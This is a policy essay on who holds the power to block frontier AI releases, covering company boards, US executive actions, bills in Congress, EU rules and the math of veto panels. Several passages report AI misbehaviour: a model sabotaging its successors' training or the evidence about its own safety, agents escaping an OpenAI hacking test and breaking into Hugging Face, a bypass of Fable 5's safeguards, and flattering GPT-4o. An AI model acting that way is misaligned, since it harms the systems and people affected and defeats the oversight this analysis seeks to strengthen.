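Requiring another sign-off helps only if staff ask for it. Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model there, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

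The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one. The tests in India were small and did no known harm. But a company that can call a release a "test" can avoid review, and directors who rely on the chief executive to tell them what was approved can't enforce the rule.

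Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of the American broadcaster NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of changes to its apps, such as new Instagram features. Previously, a product team generally needed approval from human risk assessors. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

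Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still make the new or complicated ones. NPR saw internal documents suggesting that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A fixed procedure can be more consistent than human reviewers, but if a feature harms teenagers slowly, there may never be clear outcomes to check the procedure against. Meta also let product teams control the answers that go into the system. A human reviewer who has seen a similar feature go wrong can ask a question that isn't on the form.

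These reviews show how a company can keep a review in place while removing the person who could block a change. They covered product changes, so they don't show how Meta decides on a frontier model.

### Models that are never released

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, quotes Anthropic calling it "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it.

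Using a model internally without releasing it to the public would be the safest choice if the only danger were misuse by customers. It does much less to reduce the danger that a model sabotages work or speeds up AI research beyond what people can supervise. Anthropic notes in its policy that, for now, sabotage is most likely to be a concern inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The public also gets few of the benefits that are supposed to justify the risk. An analyst quoted by Axios worried that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic kept using such models internally, Anthropic would reach human-level AI first.

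A policy that reviews models only at release would miss risks from internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process for models before internal deployment. However, the company has 30 days to publish its analysis after it decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before outsiders hear about the risk.

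OpenAI's newer framework covers internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around human oversight. Its *Preparedness Framework* goes further for the most dangerous models, requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The earliest a company can stop is before training. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. No incident had triggered the decision. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors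 evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have affected the price.

Amodei also wants lawmakers to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on improving future models. The pledge doesn't cover other internal work.

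In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the new pledge far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the pledge to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Then 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add between 360 and 540. Two weeks may be long enough to run a set of tests on a new model, but the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters went unnoticed for eleven months.

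## Government powers to block a deployment

The waiting periods that Amodei wants would need a law, and Congress has passed no law on releasing AI models. The US government has still taken two models out of use and delayed the release of three more. It used export law against Anthropic but only asked OpenAI to wait.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is the closest thing the United States has to a national procedure for reviewing a model before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the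 model with other trusted partners, whom it can choose together with the government.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval, so it gives nobody the power to block a release. It doesn't require officials to prove anything, and it contains no test that could take a model's benefits into account. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can't appeal under the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none.

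An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would hold back innovation. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days. The developer could apparently go ahead, but would risk angering an administration that has other ways to hurt it.

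### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that defend software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

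The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model.

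Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass showed almost no marginal risk, and the directive took a model away from its users for very little safety benefit. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. A bypass that reaches only minor flaws might also help someone find one that reaches serious flaws, which is a reason to act before anyone has proved harm.

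The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the procedure did not require officials to consider what the model's users would lose.

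A company can appeal such a decision within the Commerce Department. Going to court is harder, because the export statute exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

Some observers suspected a different motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since split over the label. The digital rights group EFF noted that the government put no export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated the models differently because of how dangerous they were.

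The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW, the German broadcaster. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government had obtained a new safeguard and a say in later releases in 18 days, though no statute required either.

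### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubt that export law reaches this far. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with Fable 5 releases nothing, because the user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

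Commerce's best reply is that a rival could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Enough answers might transfer much of the model's ability, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as an export of this kind, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a chatbot if it doesn't for ordinary software.

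The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building cyberattack tools, might be controlled technology. That argument supports blocking those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which is in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so its members evidently thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

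Export law is best suited to controlling a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. A control on the weights alone would mainly have blocked Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing them, and some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the bypass.

The government may have the most trouble blocking the publication of model weights, which nobody can reverse. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and publishing weights may count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the speech question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight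 models.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company's main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to cancel, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

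### The request to OpenAI

In June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

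OpenAI had planned an open launch. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI argued that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Officials can make a request without a legal trigger or proof, and the company has nothing to appeal. OpenAI could have refused this one, but it came less than two weeks after officials forced Anthropic to switch off its models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to licensing. The think tank often criticizes the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to begin cautiously with a model that is good at hacking. Even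 so, the government would not have needed to clear the launch in July unless OpenAI was waiting for permission.

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers. The White House went further in early December, when a body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

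### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would replace letters and requests with a power that Congress has defined.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government | It judges an advanced model unsafe | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Catastrophic harm is imminent | In circulation among lawmakers since October |
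| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, such as loss of control | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | It finds a model dangerous | Introduced in the House on 23 July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, which would need approval | New in the Senate in early December |

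None of these is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The Senate draft comes from two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). A company whose model the government blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the senators might not introduce a bill before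 the November election. Hashim and colleagues did not count the draft among the three serious bills under consideration in December.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a deployment only after persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the department. Developers would pay the evaluators, but the pay would not depend on their findings.

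Whether the government can block a model before going to court matters because a ruling takes time. Suppose a hearing takes ten days. If the government can block first, as the Senate draft seems to allow, a mistaken order keeps people from using a safe model for those ten days. If it has to go to court first, people are exposed to a dangerous model until the judge rules. That exposure could do far more harm than losing a safe model, since the draft covers only catastrophes, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to.

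The requirement that harm be "imminent" is also hard to meet. A model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next year would cause 100 expected deaths, but a judge might well decide that no attack was imminent. The slow harm that GPT-4o may have done to vulnerable users would not qualify, because flattery is not on the list of causes.

Anthropic wrote the draft a few months after losing Fable 5 for 18 days. Under the draft's rules, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's agreement to suspend the model, and would have lost on the evidence Anthropic describes. The draft also bars every other agency from suspending a model and overrides some state laws. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic would rewrite the part about state laws after safety advocates objected.

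The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill meant for emergencies, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after news that an OpenAI model had hacked another company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a way to shut a model down and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A company that earned $100 million a day from a model would still make more money by ignoring the order than by obeying it, unless it also faced court action or lost customers.

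The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have to work out which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third. A shutdown order would also be useless against copies of a model already downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act focuses more on routine oversight. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That version would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would require large developers to publish how they set limits on catastrophic risk and decide on deployment, and the very largest to hire licensed outside auditors. Trahan's revised version is one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues take most seriously, along with Senator Adam Schiff's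 MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let a new regulator block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before deploying a model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models. The FRONTIER bill would instead let developers deploy unless the regulator blocked them, and a slow regulator would therefore allow dangerous models to be released.

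As reported, none of the five proposals would require officials to weigh a model's benefits before stopping it. A judge hearing the Commerce Department's request under Anthropic's draft might weigh them anyway, since American judges usually consider the harm to both sides before ordering someone to stop an activity.

### State laws

State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None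 of these laws requires a developer to get the state's permission before a release, so a developer could comply with them and still release a model it had honestly described as dangerous.

The California and New York legislatures both voted to ban the release of certain models, but neither ban became law. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it.

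SB 53 can still restrain a release indirectly, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company's framework promised to withhold any model above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. Without such a specific promise, the same release would not violate the framework, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The fine is also small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

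### The European Union

The European Commission has a clearer power over general-purpose models than any American official. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model and ask the developer to correct a breach of the AI Act. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it (stopping further supply) or recall it (also taking it back from those who already have it). The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

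The Commission can ask for safeguards against a large-scale risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. The Act doesn't tell the Commission to weigh a model's benefits before withdrawing it. But EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, so a developer could argue that a narrower restriction would protect the public with less harm to users. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, though the decision normally stays in force during the case.

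The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model in the four months since it gained these powers. That is too short a time to tell whether it is reluctant to use them. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

National authorities have equivalent powers over AI systems built for particular uses, such as hiring software. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system in its own country, though other governments or the Commission can object. An authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

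Italy has already used an older law, on data protection, to stop chatbots. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy information and age checks. The same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Like the Commerce Department, the Italian officials used a law that legislators had not written for chatbots, but that law directly regulates the processing of personal data. It did not let them consider whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

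### Medical devices and robotaxis

Regulators of particular products have had the power to block sales for decades. In the United States, a company can't sell a new high-risk medical device until the FDA approves it. The company has to supply evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA must by law weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. If the FDA refuses, the company can ask for a review and then go to a federal appeals court.

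In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to screen for a disease without a doctor interpreting the result. It checks people with diabetes for eye damage. In a study of 900 patients, it detected 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 89.5% of the rest. The FDA could judge those figures because the device does one job and specialists can check its answers. A company can't easily change such a device after approval, although the FDA can approve a plan for software updates in advance.

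Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like a test of marginal risk, this has the weakness that small differences add up. General-purpose chatbots mostly avoid review, because a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company can let millions of people ask a chatbot about their symptoms without applying to the FDA, as long as it doesn't market the chatbot for diagnosis.

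Regulators can withdraw permission after a system causes harm, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise, which needed state permits to run cars without drivers. In August 2023, one state agency voted to let Cruise carry paying passengers in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and on 24 October another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The department found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

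The department didn't have to show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous on average than human drivers, or consider how many crashes they might have prevented. It told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back, and Cruise could ask for a hearing. Within days, Cruise had stopped operating its driverless cars across the country.

The department could act so quickly because Cruise needed permits to operate. Chatbots don't need permits, so an official who wants to stop one has to find another law. Even so, the department acted only after a woman had been severely injured, and the cars kept driving for three weeks after the crash. Learning about risks this way may be acceptable for robotaxis, which harm a few people at a time. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, officials would need the evidence before release, as the FDA does, even though every month of review delays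 benefits to patients and customers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can stop an activity even where no regulator has power over it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

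California has to prove its case, and OpenAI can appeal if it loses, so a final judgment could take years. Judges can order a company to change its conduct as well as to pay, and may do so before a final judgment if the state shows that it will probably win and waiting would cause serious harm. At that stage, OpenAI could point to the benefits of its work, including what it learns about its models' dangers from tests like this one.

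The attack also happened during an internal test, before OpenAI had released one of the models involved, so a regulator that examined models only shortly before public release would have been too late to prevent it. The lawsuit came even later, but a large judgment could make other developers more careful with their tests. A draft bill from one House Democrat would add to that pressure by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

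## Who should hold the power to block

Anyone with the power to block releases will sometimes stop a system that would have done more good than harm, and sometimes let a harmful one through. When several people share the power, the number of objections needed to block a release affects how often they make each mistake.

### One objection or a majority

Suppose five reviewers examine every release independently. Each wrongly objects to 10% of good releases and rightly objects to 40% of harmful ones. If any one of them can veto a release, a good one goes ahead only when all five approve it. The shares of good and harmful releases that they block are

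$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

| Rule | Good releases blocked | Harmful releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 41% | 92% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 66% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 32% |

If one release in ten is harmful, then over 100 releases the single veto blocks about 2.6 more harmful ones than the two-objection rule, but also about 30 more good ones. The single veto is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful release does more than 11 times as much damage as blocking a good one. Requiring two objections is best if the harmful release does between about 2 and 11 times as much damage, and requiring a majority is best if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

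Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show more generally that majority rule is best when each reviewer is as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and a project picked at random would break even. The five reviewers approve bad releases far more often than they reject good ones, which favours requiring more than three approvals. Sah and Stiglitz also find that when a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should rise by less than the number of new members. A bigger panel should therefore require more objections to block a release. If ten such reviewers each had a veto, they would block 65% of good releases.

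A veto inside one company also does little to stop releases by other companies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each act alone, they act too often, even if all of them want what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic one decides. If an action is harmful and a typical error in judging it is as large as the harm, there is about an even chance that at least one of four such people will go ahead. If each person can instead veto the action, the group acts too rarely, because the most pessimistic one decides.

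Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of harmful model, and each has its own panel on which any one member can block the release. Each panel has a 92% chance of stopping its company's release, but the chance that all five do is 67%. If the panels decided by majority vote instead, at least one company would almost certainly release the model. This is a strong reason to give someone the power to block releases across the whole industry.

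Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among everyone able to act. In their simulations, this did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. But they point out that such a vote may exclude people who thought a project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability to carry it out. A vote among the heads of frontier AI companies would have this fault.

### Shared blind spots

Five people with the same training who read the same test results will tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all harmful releases do a kind of damage that none of the five reviewers recognises. Each reviewer objects to 10% of these, the same rate as for good releases, and to 70% of the other half, so each still catches 40% of harmful releases overall. If any one reviewer can block a release, the group now stops 70% of harmful releases, instead of the 92% it would stop if the reviewers' misses were independent.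 It stops 41% of the unrecognised kind, but it also blocks 41% of good releases.

Adding reviewers who rely on the same evidence can't make a panel's verdict more reliable than that evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that expert panels often rely on one shared body of evidence. Many executives could have read the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and all made the same mistake.

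If a clinician who recognises 70% of the hidden cases replaces one of the five, a panel on which any member can veto stops 80% of those cases, up from 41%. Under majority rule, the panel stops only about 4%, up from 0.9%, because the other four usually outvote the clinician. A company that recruits a panel from several disciplines but decides by majority vote may therefore gain little from the added expertise.

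Discussion could help, since the clinician might persuade two colleagues, but it could also make the reviewers copy one another. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. A panel can get some of both if its members write down their verdicts before they talk.

### When a release can be undone

How much worse it is to release a harmful system than to block a good one depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the release. A developer can withdraw a bad update to a hosted chatbot within days, so suppose releasing one does only five times as much damage as withholding a good update. With the reviewers above, two objections should then be enough to block an update. If the developer instead plans to publish the model's weights, which it can't take back, releasing a harmful model might do 100 times as much damage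 as withholding a good one, and one objection should be enough.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but nobody has been able to get rid of them since.

Hosting a model makes its release reversible only if someone is watching for harm and has the authority to act. Some of the harm attributed to GPT-4o built up over months of conversation, during which OpenAI could technically have withdrawn the model at any time.

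People can also undo a block. If one objection led only to a two-week pause, a mistaken objection would delay the product by two weeks instead of ending it, so a company could let any reviewer call a pause. The clinician could use the time to collect evidence and persuade colleagues, and a longer block would need more votes. A second pause should require new evidence, to prevent endless delay.

### Seven candidates

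Whoever can block a release should ideally understand the system, have no stake in releasing it, answer to somebody for mistakes and act before the harm is done, but nobody does well on all four.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Best on the system | None | To the board and shareholders | Hours |
| Internal safety officer | Nearly as good | Weak if executives can dismiss them | To executives or the board | Hours |
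| Board or trust | Mostly what executives tell it | Moderate | To shareholders; a trust may answer to almost nobody | Days |
| Outside panel | Broad, but limited by its access | Good if the developer doesn't choose or pay it | Weak unless it publishes reasons | Weeks |
| Regulator | Good if it can hire experts and run tests | From the company, but perhaps not from politicians | To the legislature and courts | Weeks or months |
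| Court | What the two sides present | Strong | Written reasons and appeals | Hours for a temporary order, years for a final one |
| People affected | Best on their own lives | Strong | They bear the result | Months |

Executives should keep the power to refuse a release, since they often hear of a problem first. Letting them approve one on their own is harder to defend. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) complain that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model crossed it and decided what to do. They note that governments don't let food and drug companies be the only judges of their own products' safety.

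An internal safety officer can object early, but may have to oppose everyone they work with. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) explains why a group can lose the ability to judge independently. The group rarely needs independent judgement, so agreeing with colleagues usually works well, but people can't develop that judgement suddenly when the usual routine fails. A company could help by letting only the board dismiss the officer and by asking the officer to argue against some routine releases, so that objecting becomes an ordinary part of the job.

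Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but who pays them, and how much, could compromise their independence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who receive competitive salaries from Anthropic's investors won't be independent. Karpf compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors work inside banks too, but the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

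Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, Amodei's example of such an evaluator, is "not meaningfully independent" and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has nonetheless publicly faulted one of Anthropic's risk ratings. A law could answer part of the objection by requiring companies to give evaluators access and by funding the evaluators through a levy on the industry. The gap in salaries would remain, and a regulator would face it too.

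A regulator is the only candidate in the table that can routinely compare models from different companies and hold them to one standard, although it may not know enough to do this well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the Trump administration had hired none of the experts it needed before it began restricting models in June. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). A court would know even less about the technology, but judges are well placed to check whether a regulator followed its own rules.

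The people affected have the strongest moral claim to a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that any one of three people could start. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful. Counting only the three votes seems wrong. But a vote of everyone affected can still fail to protect a minority. If criminals would use the hypothetical medical model against 100,000 people in a country of 10 million, those people have only 1% of the votes. A seat on the panel that can call a pause would protect them better.

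### Who has to prove what

Suppose a regulator decides that a medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Testers run 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but that is still ten times the regulator's limit. An objector has no example of dangerous advice either. The regulator must therefore block the chatbot if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but people can start using it if the objector has to prove that it is dangerous.

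The developer should usually have the burden of proof, because it can run another 27,000 test conversations and the objector probably can't. The developer also expects to profit from the release. If the objector had the burden, a developer could improve its chances of releasing the system by testing less, since any test might produce evidence against release.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe, so a developer that had to do so could release nothing, however careful it was. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable only if the regulator states what would meet it, such as a certain number of clean tests and a safety case that survives hostile review. Once the developer has met that standard, anyone who still objects should have to give a specific reason.

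The burden of proof could also vary with what is at stake. A developer should have to show more to publish a model's weights than to give 20 hospitals access to a hosted model. Officials should usually have to produce some evidence before withdrawing a model already in wide use, because people depend on it. They shouldn't have to wait for proof if the possible harm is severe and the withdrawal would be brief.

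### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle applies when nobody can prove in time whether an activity is harmful. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, whereas the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

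The case for precaution in AI is that wrongly releasing a model can do harm that nobody can estimate or reverse, such as helping to start an epidemic. If a company wrongly delays a model for three months, its users lose three months of benefits, which someone can estimate. Waiting also gives people time to learn whether releasing the model would be a mistake.

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including delay. A drug regulator that demands more trials protects patients from bad drugs but lets others die whom good drugs would have saved. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people easily imagine the victims of a new drug and rarely think of the patients who died waiting for it.

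This objection refutes the strong version but is compatible with a weaker one. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider what the precautions cost.

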